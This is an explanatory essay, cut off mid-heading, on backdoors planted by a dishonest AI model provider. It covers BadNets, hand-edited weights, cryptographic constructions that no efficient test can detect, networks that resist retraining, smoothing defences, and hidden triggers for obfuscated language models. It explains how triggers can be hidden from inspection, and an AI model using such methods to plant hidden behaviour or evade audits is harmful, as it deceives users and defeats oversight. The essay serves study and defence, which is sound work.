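# Backdoors planted by a dishonest AI model provider: what the results prove and where they stop applying

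## Who can attack a language model, and what a backdoor is

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that somebody has planted and that appears only when the input meets a secret condition. On ordinary requests, the model works like any other. When the condition is met, it does what the attacker wanted, such as answering a request it would normally refuse or writing code with a security hole. Researchers first planted backdoors in image classifiers in 2017, and have since planted them in the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

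Much of this research assumes the attacker is the provider, the party that trains, publishes or runs a model that others rely on. A dishonest provider can choose the training data, write the training code and edit the finished model. Someone who only posts text on a website can do none of this, so results about one attacker may not hold for the other. It therefore matters who can interfere with a model and at what stage of its development.

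### How a model is made and delivered

A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it continues a piece of text. Developers set these numbers in stages, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of web pages, code and other text. This stage provides most of the model's knowledge and accounts for most of the computing cost. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with the answers it should give. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

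The order of training stages varies. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, shows a typical pipeline with fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of six models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the reverse order. The largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then "mid-trained" on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. The team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions of that model for search, tool use and other kinds of work, merged their weights into one model, and finished with supervised fine-tuning. Everything after mid-training took 13.3 days. An attacker who can reach only one stage needs the planted behaviour to survive any later stages.

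The developer can then either release the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, or keep them private and sell access to a hosted service. Customers often adapt the model. They may fine-tune it on their own data or load an adapter, a small file of additional weights that changes the model's behaviour without replacing it. The K2 Team, for instance, publishes adapters that speed up text generation, in files separate from the models.

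### Triggers, payloads and how to count them

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and of what the defender can see and do. Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, a set of MIT lecture notes, get by with two parts, the adversary's capabilities and its goal. For backdoors the defender's side needs stating too. A defender with black-box access can only send queries and read the replies, whereas one with white-box access can read all the weights. (Many papers use the same two terms for the attacker's view, which causes some confusion.)

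A backdoored coding assistant might normally write safe database queries, but when the file it is working on contains the comment "sync: legacy-7", it pastes whatever a website visitor types straight into the query, which lets an outsider read or delete the data. The comment is the trigger, the input or part of an input that activates the backdoor. Writing the unsafe query is the payload, what the model does when the trigger is present. An engineer who tests the assistant on a thousand ordinary files will probably notice nothing wrong, because none of them contains the comment.

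Two numbers describe how well such a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and the false positive rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which it appears. If the assistant writes the flaw into 180 of 200 files with the comment and 3 of 1,000 files without it, the attack success rate is 90% and the false positive rate is 0.3%. Coding assistants without a backdoor also write unsafe queries occasionally, so those three files prove little until someone compares them with such an assistant's output.

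Measured results can be much worse for the attacker. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, fine-tuned four small, older language models on 400 harmful requests containing the made-up word "BadMagic", paired with compliant answers, and 400 harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals. The models then complied with between 85.7% (TinyLlama) and 95.2% (GPT-2) of new requests containing the trigger. Without the trigger, TinyLlama refused 98.7% of the time, but GPT-2 refused only 78.9%, a false positive rate of about 21%. Anyone who had tested that GPT-2 model with harmful requests would have seen that something was wrong, though not necessarily that it had a backdoor.

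Makhlouf and colleagues stress that planting a backdoor and activating it are separate steps, which require different powers. Planting requires some control over the model's training or weights. To activate the backdoor, somebody only has to get an input containing the trigger to the model, in the example by getting the comment into a programmer's file. The planting step also distinguishes backdoors from jailbreaks and other trick inputs, which exploit weaknesses that nobody put there.

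### The dishonest trainer of 2017

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the dishonest provider to the literature. Training a neural network took weeks on expensive hardware, so many users paid a cloud company to do it. In the paper's threat model, the user specifies the network's architecture and sends the training data, and the trainer sends back weights. The trainer may produce those weights in any way, including by adding training examples, changing the settings, or writing the weights by hand. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so they measure the network's accuracy on held-back data and accept the network only if it reaches a set target.

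Gu and colleagues described the secret condition as a function $P$, with $P(x)=1$ if the input $x$ contains the trigger and $P(x)=0$ otherwise. The attacker wants a network that passes the accuracy check but gives a different answer from the honest network whenever $P(x)=1$. The check cannot catch this, because the held-back data contain no triggers. In one experiment, the trigger for a handwritten-digit classifier was a single bright pixel in the corner of the image. The error on normal images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while the network misread at least 99.9% of triggered images in the way the attacker had chosen. In another, a traffic-sign detector mistook more than 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a sticker the size of a Post-it note. Gu and colleagues also studied what happens when a user downloads a trained network and retrains part of it for a new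 task. A detector with a backdoor for American signs, after retraining on Swedish ones, classified 74.9% of normal images and 61.6% of triggered images correctly, so the backdoor had survived in weakened form.

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) pointed out that Gu and colleagues assumed a trainer free to do anything, but planted their backdoors by data poisoning, that is, by adding or altering training examples. In a few of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues also had to adjust the training settings. Their result is therefore relevant to people who supply data as well as people who train models. However, the lowest share of poisoned images for which they reported success with the digits was 10%, far more than anyone could contribute by writing for the open web.

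### Five attackers, from weakest to strongest

The table orders five possible attackers by their power over the finished model.

| Attacker | What it can change | What the customer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who adds text to the web | A few documents, with no say over whether the developer collects or keeps them | The training data, if the developer publishes them; otherwise only the model |
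| A seller of training data | Whole batches of examples, including the answers the model should learn | The developer can read every example it buys; the developer's own customers usually cannot |
| A publisher of adapters | Every number in the add-on file | All the adapter's weights, and how the model behaves with and without it |
| A publisher of whole models | Data, training code, random choices and every weight, until release | All the weights; the training history only if the publisher releases it |
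| A company that trains and also runs the model | All of that, at any time, and the handling of each request | Only the replies |

People who publish on the web have an opportunity to attack a language model because developers need so much text that they train on strangers' writing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts the text corpus for Claude Opus 5 at more than ten trillion tokens. The sources include the company's own web crawler, the public archive Common Crawl, datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, and the chats of users who agreed to it. The summary doesn't let an outsider identify whose writing was included. An attacker also doesn't have to wait for a crawler to collect a page. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and NIST warns that an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

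Data sellers can influence the model more directly. Anthropic says it obtains private datasets "covering diverse domains and content types" from third parties, which it does not name. A seller of fine-tuning examples supplies both the request and the answer, so it can pair the trigger with the payload directly. Fine-tuning also involves far less other data to dilute them. The seller's one disadvantage is that the buyer can read the examples.

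The publisher of an adapter is the first attacker in this order who controls weights. NIST draws the same line between data poisoning, where the attacker controls some of the training data, and model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model and its parameters. Adapter publishers fit the order least neatly, because they set the adapter's weights directly but do not control the base model. The customer also has the useful option of running the base model without the adapter and comparing it with the altered one.

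Someone who downloads a whole model from a dishonest publisher normally has no such copy. According to Vaikuntanathan and colleagues, this attacker may tamper with the data, the training algorithm, the model itself, and even the randomness used in training, such as the order of the examples. How much the customer can check depends on the release. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another family of open models, distinguishes open-weight releases, which contain only the final weights, from fully open ones, which also include the data and the intermediate stages. *K2-Horizon* is fully open, with 380 saved checkpoints, the logs of 58 training runs and 21.6 terabytes of training data. This gives the customer a great deal to search through, but it cannot by itself prove that the published weights came from the published data. Somebody would have to repeat the training to prove that, or the publisher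 would have to attach a cryptographic proof of the computation, as Hong and colleagues suggest.

A company that runs the model as a service can swap it after a customer tests it and before they use it, whereas weights on the customer's own disk stay the same. The service's customer also has only black-box access to the model.

### What carries over from one attacker to another

An attack that works for someone with few powers also works for someone with more, because the stronger attacker can do whatever the weaker one did. If a stranger can plant the database flaw by posting programming tutorials, so can the company that chooses which tutorials go into the training data. For the same reason, a defence that holds against a strong attacker also holds against a weaker one. A scan of the weights that catches anything a model publisher could write into them will also catch a backdoor that arrived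 with purchased data. Both inferences require that the stronger attacker has all the weaker one's powers, and that the defender can see and do the same things in both cases.

Neither inference can be reversed. A dishonest provider is the hardest attacker to defend against because it starts from the easiest position. If a defence works against a dishonest provider, that is strong evidence that it works against other attackers, but an attack that works for a dishonest provider may be only weak evidence that anyone else could carry it out.

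Hong and colleagues showed that defences built for weak attackers can fail against a strong one. They planted backdoors in finished image classifiers by changing the weights by hand, without training. They looked for neurons whose removal hardly affected accuracy, enlarged the weights leading into them until the neurons responded almost only to the trigger, and connected them to the answer the attacker wanted. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time on four datasets, and accuracy fell by about 3%. Many existing defences failed because their designers had assumed that backdoors come from poisoned data and leave the traces that poisoning leaves. To prepare for later fine-tuning by the customer, the attacker can keep the altered neurons near zero on normal inputs, so that fine-tuning hardly changes their weights.

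Some attacks depend on a power that weaker attackers lack. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues present one construction in which the trainer replaces the random numbers that make up a model's first layer with numbers that look random but follow a secret pattern. People who write web pages or sell training data can't choose those numbers. So a proof that a trainer can hide a backdoor this way from every efficient test, in a precise sense of "hide", doesn't establish whether a data supplier could also hide one from every such test.

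## Why a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor that no efficient test finds

For several years after Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in image classifiers, researchers published new attacks, then methods that detected them, then attacks that those methods missed. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can build backdoors that escape every efficient test, including tests nobody has invented yet, as long as certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Their results concern classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, rather than language models. Even so, they are the strongest support for the view that customers can't protect themselves from a dishonest provider by inspecting what they receive.

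### The bank and its loan classifier

In the paper's main example, a bank pays a company called Snoogle to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or rejects the loan. The bank then measures the classifier's accuracy on data it has kept back. The bank can easily run this check, and Snoogle would find it hard to cheat, but it shows almost nothing about how the classifier handles inputs that rarely occur.

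Snoogle has planted a backdoor that lets it get any application past the classifier by changing it very slightly. It then sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers which small changes to make to their details, such as asking for $20,013 instead of $20,000. In the earlier example of the coding assistant, the trigger was one fixed comment. Snoogle instead has a backdoor key, secret information that turns any ordinary input into a triggered one, so the changes can differ from one customer to the next.

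Suppose the bank suspects a backdoor. It can test the classifier for as long as it likes and hire experts to read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether Snoogle can hide the backdoor so that the bank learns nothing from either.

### What "undetectable" means

Let Train be the honest training algorithm, the one the bank believes it is paying for. It returns a classifier $h$ that answers 1 (approve) or −1 (reject). A backdoor is a pair of algorithms:

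- Backdoor, which Snoogle runs in place of Train. It returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a backdoor key $bk$.
- Activate, which takes an input $x$ and the key, and returns an input $x'$ such that $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$. The distance between $x$ and $x'$ may not exceed a fixed limit $\gamma$.

For models that return a score between −1 and 1, the authors use a version in which the key holder also chooses the answer.

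Honest training involves random numbers, so it produces a slightly different classifier each time. The definition of undetectability therefore compares the two training procedures rather than two particular classifiers. Imagine a tester $A$ who receives a classifier from one procedure or the other and outputs 1 if it looks backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every efficient $A$,

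$$\left|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\right| \le n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

The security parameter $n$ sets the size of the secrets Snoogle uses. The right-hand side is a quantity that shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power of $1/n$. "Efficient" means the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. If an efficient test flags 2% of honest classifiers, it also flags 2% of backdoored ones, give or take a negligible amount, so its verdict doesn't help the tester tell them apart.

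Undetectability has two main strengths, black-box and white-box, depending on the tester's access. Both imply that the backdoored classifier is about as accurate as an honestly trained one, since otherwise a tester could detect the backdoor by measuring accuracy.

Goldwasser and colleagues also define non-replicability, which concerns what people can learn by watching the backdoor in use. The definition compares two people who have the backdoored classifier but not the key. One of them can also ask the key holder for triggered versions of as many inputs as they like. The backdoor is non-replicable if this person is no better than the other at producing a pair of nearby inputs that the classifier treats differently, without reusing a triggered input they have already seen. The comparison is necessary because many classifiers have adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake,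 even without a backdoor.

### A checksum with 128 secret bits

The paper begins with a simple construction that shows why testing from outside fails. Snoogle takes a finished network and divides its input numbers into 128 groups. For each group, it writes 1 if an odd number of them are zero or positive, and 0 if an even number are, so every input yields a 128-bit string. Snoogle picks one such string at random and keeps it secret.

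It then adds a small circuit beside the original network. The circuit computes the 128 bits of each input and compares them with the secret string. If any bit differs, the combined network returns the original network's answer. If all the bits match, it returns the answer indicated by the sign of one reserved input number.

To trigger the backdoor, Snoogle compares the two strings and flips the sign of one number in each group that doesn't match. This takes at most 128 flips, and about 64 on average, plus one more if the reserved number has the wrong sign. Flipping the signs of a few numbers close to zero changes very little in an input with many thousands of numbers.

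A tester who doesn't know the string has to hit it by luck. There are $2^{128}$ possible strings, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. A tester who sends $10^{15}$ queries has at most a chance of

$$\frac{10^{15}}{3.4\times 10^{38}} \approx 3\times 10^{-24}$$

of triggering the backdoor even once. At a billion queries per second, this test would take about twelve days. An even chance of success would take some $5\times 10^{21}$ years. The failures don't help the tester to aim better either, since each one rules out a single string.

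However, the secret string is in the weights, because the circuit needs it for the comparison. Anyone who can read the weights can find the string and trigger the backdoor. An observer without the weights could also work out the string from enough triggered inputs.

### Replacing the checksum with a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures to fix the second problem, that others can learn to use the backdoor. Software companies use these signatures to prove that an update comes from them. The company computes a signature for each message with a secret signing key, and publishes a matching verification key that lets anyone check signatures but not create them. Even someone who has obtained valid signatures on many messages of their own choosing can't efficiently produce a new valid one.

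Snoogle generates such a pair of keys and treats every input as three parts, $x=(w, y, \sigma)$. The main content is in $w$, while $y$ is a single bit and $\sigma$ has as many bits as a signature. Snoogle picks bits for $y$ and $\sigma$ that hardly affect what the input means. In an ordinary input, these bits are just part of the data.

A verifier runs beside the original classifier $h$ and checks whether $\sigma$ is a valid signature on the message $(w,y)$. If it is, the verifier overrides the classifier:

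$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if the signature is valid}\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The backdoor key is the signing key. To get a loan approved, Snoogle sets $y=0$, signs $(w,0)$ and writes the signature into the last part of the application. If the signature has $n$ bits, at most $n+1$ bits of the input change.

Black-box testing fails because $\tilde h$ and $h$ give the same answer to every input without a valid signature. A tester who found an input on which they differ would have forged a signature. This holds whether the tester fixes the queries in advance or adapts them to earlier answers. The honest model is the original classifier $h$, which can be any classifier. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography also depends on this assumption.

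Reading the weights helps the customer more, because they contain the verification key. The customer can use it to check whether a given input is a trigger, but still cannot produce one, because the weights do not contain the signing key. Trigger inversion, the search of a model's weights or behaviour for triggers, cannot succeed here because finding one would again mean forging a signature.

Someone who inspects the model's weights may well notice the signature verifier. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, describes it as easy to find this way. A customer who finds the verifier can remove it, or can copy the verification key and use it to screen incoming applications for triggers. The signature construction is therefore undetectable only in the black-box sense. It is most dangerous to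 customers who never look inside the model, including everyone who uses a model through a hosted service.

The signature also makes the backdoor non-replicable, so a customer who buys a cleaned profile can submit it again but cannot use it to clean a friend's. Anyone who has the classifier could generate their own key pair, put their verification key into a copy, and make as many triggered inputs for that copy as they liked. Those inputs would look just like the ones Snoogle sells, so nobody can learn anything from Snoogle's examples that they couldn't have learned alone.

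The attacker has to hide a signature in the input, and common signatures are 512 bits long. A loan application with five fields has far fewer bits that a customer could change unnoticed, so the bank example illustrates the attack but is not a practical target. Images are more suitable because even a 28 by 28 greyscale picture has 784 pixels, and nobody would see a change in the lowest bit of each. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a working version for image classifiers and identifies the computation needed to check signatures as its main drawback. The verifier need not make the network much deeper, however. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, for one family of signatures, it fits into four layers.

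### Hiding the key in the random numbers

The paper's other main construction survives white-box inspection, but only for classifiers that come from particular training methods. The main one is random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007 as a cheap substitute for a more expensive kind of classifier. Its classifiers have the form

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right).$$

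The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. For each of $m$ features, the algorithm draws a list $g_i$ of $d$ random numbers from a normal distribution and a random shift $b_i$ between 0 and 1. To compute $\langle g_i,x\rangle$, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The cosine turns this into a feature between −1 and 1, and the sign of the weighted sum of the features decides the class. Training sets only the weights $w_i$, while the $g_i$ and $b_i$ keep their random values.

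Snoogle tampers only with the $g_i$. It picks a secret list of numbers, the key $bk$, and then draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i,bk\rangle$ lies very close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 3.5 or −1.5. Otherwise it follows the honest algorithm on the bank's own data.

To trigger the backdoor, Snoogle adds the key to the input. Suppose one feature has $\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i=0.1$, so it equals $\cos(0.2\pi)\approx 0.81$. If $\langle g_i,bk\rangle=3.5$, adding the key changes the sum to 3.6, and the feature becomes $\cos(7.2\pi)\approx -0.81$. For another feature, $\langle g_i,bk\rangle$ might be −1.5, with the same effect. Adding any half-integer shifts the cosine's angle by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. Every feature changes sign, so their weighted sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. The proof assumes that the weighted sum isn't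 extremely close to zero before the key is added, since the $\langle g_i,bk\rangle$ are only approximately half-integers.

The change to the input can be small. For any whole number $c$, Snoogle can choose a key with at most $d^{1/c}$ non-zero entries and length $2d^{1/2c}$. With 10,000 input numbers and $c=2$, the key changes at most 100 of them and has length 20.

Even a tester with the full list of weights can't see this. Plotted as points in $d$-dimensional space, the honest $g_i$ form a round cloud. The backdoored ones lie in thin parallel layers stacked along the direction of the key, so cryptographers call their distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are obvious when viewed edge-on, but from nearly every other angle the cloud looks round. The number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of non-zero entries in the key.

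The difficulty of finding the direction is a well-supported assumption. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers have studied for decades the problem of finding, even approximately, the shortest step between two of its points. In 2021 Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved that anyone who could efficiently tell Gaussian pancakes from a round cloud could also solve such problems with a quantum computer. Goldwasser and colleagues connected this result to backdoors. Given an efficient test for the backdoor, someone with an unidentified collection of $g_i$ could train the weights $w_i$ on top of them, run the test on the finished classifier, and learn which kind of collection they had. If the lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers, no efficient test can detect the backdoor.

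In November 2026 Anthropic released a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack exploits the special algebraic structure of certain lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for cryptography based on them. The backdoor proof relies on the hardness of problems on unstructured lattices, so the new attack does not undermine it.

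### A working version, and two weaknesses

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the random-features backdoor with ordinary scientific Python libraries. Their main test used 64 input numbers, 1,200 features and a key with ten non-zero entries. The backdoored classifier was 68.8% accurate, and an honest one was 68.4% accurate. Adding the key reversed 86.9% of the backdoored classifier's answers, while adding a random fake key reversed 48.9%, about what chance would give. The real key did not reverse every answer because the $\langle g_i,bk\rangle$ were not close enough to half-integers. When Collins and colleagues brought them closer, it reversed at least 99.8% of answers.

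Collins and colleagues also ran six statistical tests, three on the random numbers and three on the classifier's behaviour, and none of them detected the backdoor. This is weak evidence because they didn't establish that the tests were sensitive enough to detect one. They tried to check this by comparing two honest classifiers, and again no test raised an alarm, but that only shows that the tests give few false alarms. Nor did anyone try an attack designed to find the hidden direction. Hardness results for lattices apply as the dimensions grow, and Collins and colleagues say that their sizes, at most 128 inputs and 40 non-zero entries, may be too small to be secure. Their work shows that an attacker can plant the backdoor without special tools or cryptographic software, but the evidence that it is undetectable is still the proof.

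The construction has a serious practical weakness, which Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge. Activate adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees an application before and after cleaning can subtract one from the other to get the key. Snoogle's first customer has both versions and could set up a competing service. That customer could also expose Snoogle, because anyone with the key and the weights can check whether $\langle g_i,bk\rangle$ is close to a half-integer for every feature. In an honest classifier, only about a fifth of the features would come within 0.1 of one. Collins and colleagues add that a bank that keeps its past applications might notice the same difference recurring between otherwise unrelated inputs. The proof doesn't rule this out because it covers only inspection of the model.

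Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) raised a different objection in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Goldwasser and colleagues never analysed how well someone without the key could fool the same classifier. Such a person can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides, an observation that Bogdanov and colleagues credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. If so, Snoogle has hidden its tampering perfectly but gained no ability that a skilled stranger lacks. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable still holds, but the random-features construction becomes much less alarming as an attack. Bogdanov and colleagues designed their own construction, for deeper networks, to avoid this problem.

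By contrast, only the key holder can use the signature backdoor, but anyone who reads the weights may find it. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether one backdoor could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable in a classifier from a natural training method. They also gave another white-box construction, for networks with a single layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. Its proof relies on a different hard problem. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that both white-box proofs need the honest weights to come from a known random distribution. The finished weights of a large trained network don't meet this condition.

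### Training the backdoor away

A customer who can't detect a backdoor might still try to remove it by training the network a little further. Training usually works by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the error and then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. If no tiny change to any weight affects the error, the weights don't change.

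Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can modify any network so that gradient descent doesn't change it. The trainer makes three copies of the network and adds a final unit that outputs the majority of their answers. Changing one weight in a copy can affect only that copy, and the other two still determine the majority. The final unit's weights are set so that a small change to any one of them doesn't alter the output either. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight, and gradient descent leaves the whole network, including any backdoor, unchanged. The new network gives the same answers as the original, but is about three times as large and has one extra layer.

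An attacker would probably not want to use the theorem in this form, because a customer who fine-tunes the network on new data and finds that nothing changes has good reason to be suspicious. The proof also relies on units that output exactly 0 or 1, whereas most modern networks use smoother ones.

The signature backdoor survives further training in a less conspicuous way. The customer can't produce a valid signature, so their training data will contain none, and the verifier will always output "invalid". If the verifier is built from suitable units, small changes to its weights don't alter that output, so gradient descent leaves those weights unchanged while the rest of the network learns normally. The effect of further training on the random-features backdoor was left as an open question.

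### The authors' own remedies

Goldwasser and colleagues first discuss verifying the training itself. The bank could require a cryptographic proof of the computation from Snoogle, which it could check without repeating the training. However, a proof that Snoogle ran the right algorithm on the right data would not rule out the random-features backdoor, because Snoogle plants it by tampering only with the random numbers. These need certifying too. The bank could supply them, Snoogle could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

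Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training alone. A more basic limit is that the proof works only if the bank knows exactly which computation it wants. Many customers pay a provider for its expertise, including its choice of data, architecture and training method, so they have no specification to check the work against.

The second remedy doesn't require the provider's cooperation. Instead of running the classifier once on each application, the bank runs it on many copies with random noise added, and averages the scores. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the original and triggered versions get nearly the same average. For a model with scores between −1 and 1 and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the averaged score $\bar h$ satisfies

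$$|\bar h(x)-\bar h(x')|\le \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|,$$

whatever the provider has done to the model. The cost is a loss of accuracy. Averaging can add up to $2L\sigma\sqrt d$ to the average error, where $L$ measures how quickly the correct answer changes as the input changes.

These guarantees are weak at realistic sizes. In the paper's example, the correct answer changes very slowly, with $L=d^{-3/4}$. With 10,000 input numbers and an original error of 0.1, the noise raises the error to at most 0.3, and the score is guaranteed to move by no more than 0.25 only for changes of length up to about 0.065. The random-features key in the earlier example was far longer, with length 20. The averaging also takes a lot of computation. Under the paper's bound, estimating the average to within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 106,000 runs for each application. Smoothing may do better in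 practice than these worst-case bounds suggest, and the paper cites experiments in which similar methods preserved accuracy.

Smoothing also requires the bank to know roughly how large the triggering changes are. If Snoogle knows how much noise the bank adds, it can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, or protect the signature with an error-correcting code so that it survives the noise. Still, smoothing can weaken a backdoor without finding it. In *Backdoors in ML*, a guest lecture at MIT, Vafa (2026) presented removing backdoors without detecting them as the general answer to undetectable backdoors.

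### How decisive the results are

Goldwasser and colleagues call their findings "decisive negative results towards current forms of accountability in the delegation of learning". There is a good case for "decisive", because the proofs cover all efficient detectors at once, whereas an experiment in which ten detectors miss a backdoor leaves open that an eleventh would find it. The proofs depend on assumptions that cryptographers have tried hard to break. The random-features construction also works when the customer dictates both the algorithm and the data, which leaves the attacker very little freedom.

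Undetectable backdoors also make efficient robustness tests unreliable. Suppose an honest training method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, and a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor with respect to that method. The backdoored classifier then has an adversarial example close to every input. Yet any efficient test that certifies the honest classifiers as robust must also certify the backdoored ones, because otherwise the test would detect the backdoor.

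"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a competent attacker can build some backdoors that efficient tests of a stated kind cannot detect. The result holds for any classifier if the tests only query the model, but it is proved for only two training methods if the tests read the weights. The paper's claim that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is therefore broader than its theorems. Many real backdoors are far easier to find. For example, the GPT-2 model that Makhlouf and colleagues backdoored often complied with harmful requests even without the trigger.

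Whether a defender can detect a backdoor also depends on what the attacker is allowed to choose. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a game in which the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, and the defender must recognise that trigger when it arrives as an input. The defender can win whenever the functions involved are simple enough to learn efficiently from examples. Roughly, the defender can train a fresh copy on the suspect function's answers to ordinary inputs and look for inputs on which the two disagree. For general programs of moderate size, the attacker wins if indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful form of program scrambling, exists. Goldwasser and colleagues instead let the attacker design the trigger and the model together, which is realistic for a dishonest trainer but not for every attacker.

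The proofs also give no reason to think that a particular model contains a backdoor. Michael Kim, who co-wrote the proofs, said in an interview reprinted in BINUS University's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm* that the result doesn't mean all models have backdoors, "but they could". If a test gives the same results for honest and backdoored models, passing it should leave the customer as suspicious as before. The customer has to judge the provider by other evidence, such as its incentives, its record and what it would lose if exposed.

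The bank may be able to limit the damage from a backdoor even if nobody can detect it. The theorems concern the classifier, but the bank's losses also depend on how it uses the classifier's answers. It could have an employee review every large loan, or compare approvals with later defaults. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that research should turn to neutralising backdoors without detecting them. OpenAI Forum's *On Trust*, a summary of a later talk by Goldwasser, also warns that audits fall short and calls for mitigation.

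Someone who only supplies training data can't choose the random numbers or directly build a signature verifier into the network. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable in the white-box sense, because poisoning tends to leave statistical traces that existing methods can find.

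## How far the proofs reach the models in use

The white-box proofs of 2022 don't cover the large trained networks that people download, because nobody can write down the distribution of weights that normal training produces. Several later papers try to extend the proofs towards such models. Each extension requires a choice of which honest model the tester should compare with the backdoored one.

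The proofs need an honest model with enough known randomness to hide a backdoor in, and normal training doesn't produce one. A single finished network can't serve as the honest model, because a tester with a copy could compare it with the provider's model weight by weight.

### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) gets this randomness from obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. In the paper's "honest obfuscated pipeline", the provider trains a network by any method, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. An honest provider might do this because readable weights can reveal its methods and parts of its training data.

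The proof assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. This guarantee alone doesn't hide a backdoor, because a backdoored circuit gives a different output on triggered inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore add a pseudorandom generator $G$, which stretches a short random string into one twice as long that no efficient test can tell from a truly random string.

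Suppose the attacker picks a secret string $s^*$ of 128 bits and stores only $G(s^*)$, which has 256 bits, in the circuit. The backdoored circuit reads the least significant bits of its input as a string $r$ and a digital signature. It then computes

$$\tilde C(x)=\begin{cases}\hat C(x) & \text{if } G(r)=G(s^*)\text{ and the signature is valid}\\ C(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $C$ is the honest circuit and $\hat C$ does whatever the attacker wants.

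If $G(s^*)$ is replaced with a truly random 256-bit string, no efficient test can detect the change. $G$ has at most $2^{128}$ outputs among the $2^{256}$ possible strings, so the chance that $G(r)$ equals the random string for some $r$ is at most $2^{-128}$. This means the new circuit almost certainly never triggers and agrees with $C$ on every input, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The backdoored circuit is therefore indistinguishable from the honest one.

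The signature also makes the backdoor non-replicable, so the construction combines two properties that no 2022 construction had together. It works with any training method, as long as the model is obfuscated afterward. Kalavasis and colleagues think a white-box result is unlikely to cover arbitrary training without some such restriction.

The method extends to language models. Text has no least significant bits to overwrite, so the attacker hides the string and the signature in the wording of the prompt by steganography, which conceals one message inside another. When the model detects them, a second, malicious language model supplies the answer. This requires a suitable steganographic function, and the honest language model must again be obfuscated.

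Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as "purely theoretical", so there are no measurements of the resources they require. Bogdanov and colleagues call these constructions far from practical and object that the honest models are contrived.

*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) puts a backdoor in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, it compiles cryptographic functions into modules and inserts them into the weights. No efficient search can then find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with access to all the weights. This defeats trigger inversion, but the construction isn't fully undetectable in the white-box sense. Like the signature verifier of 2022, it protects the trigger but doesn't hide that something has been added to the model.

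### Image classifiers with added noise

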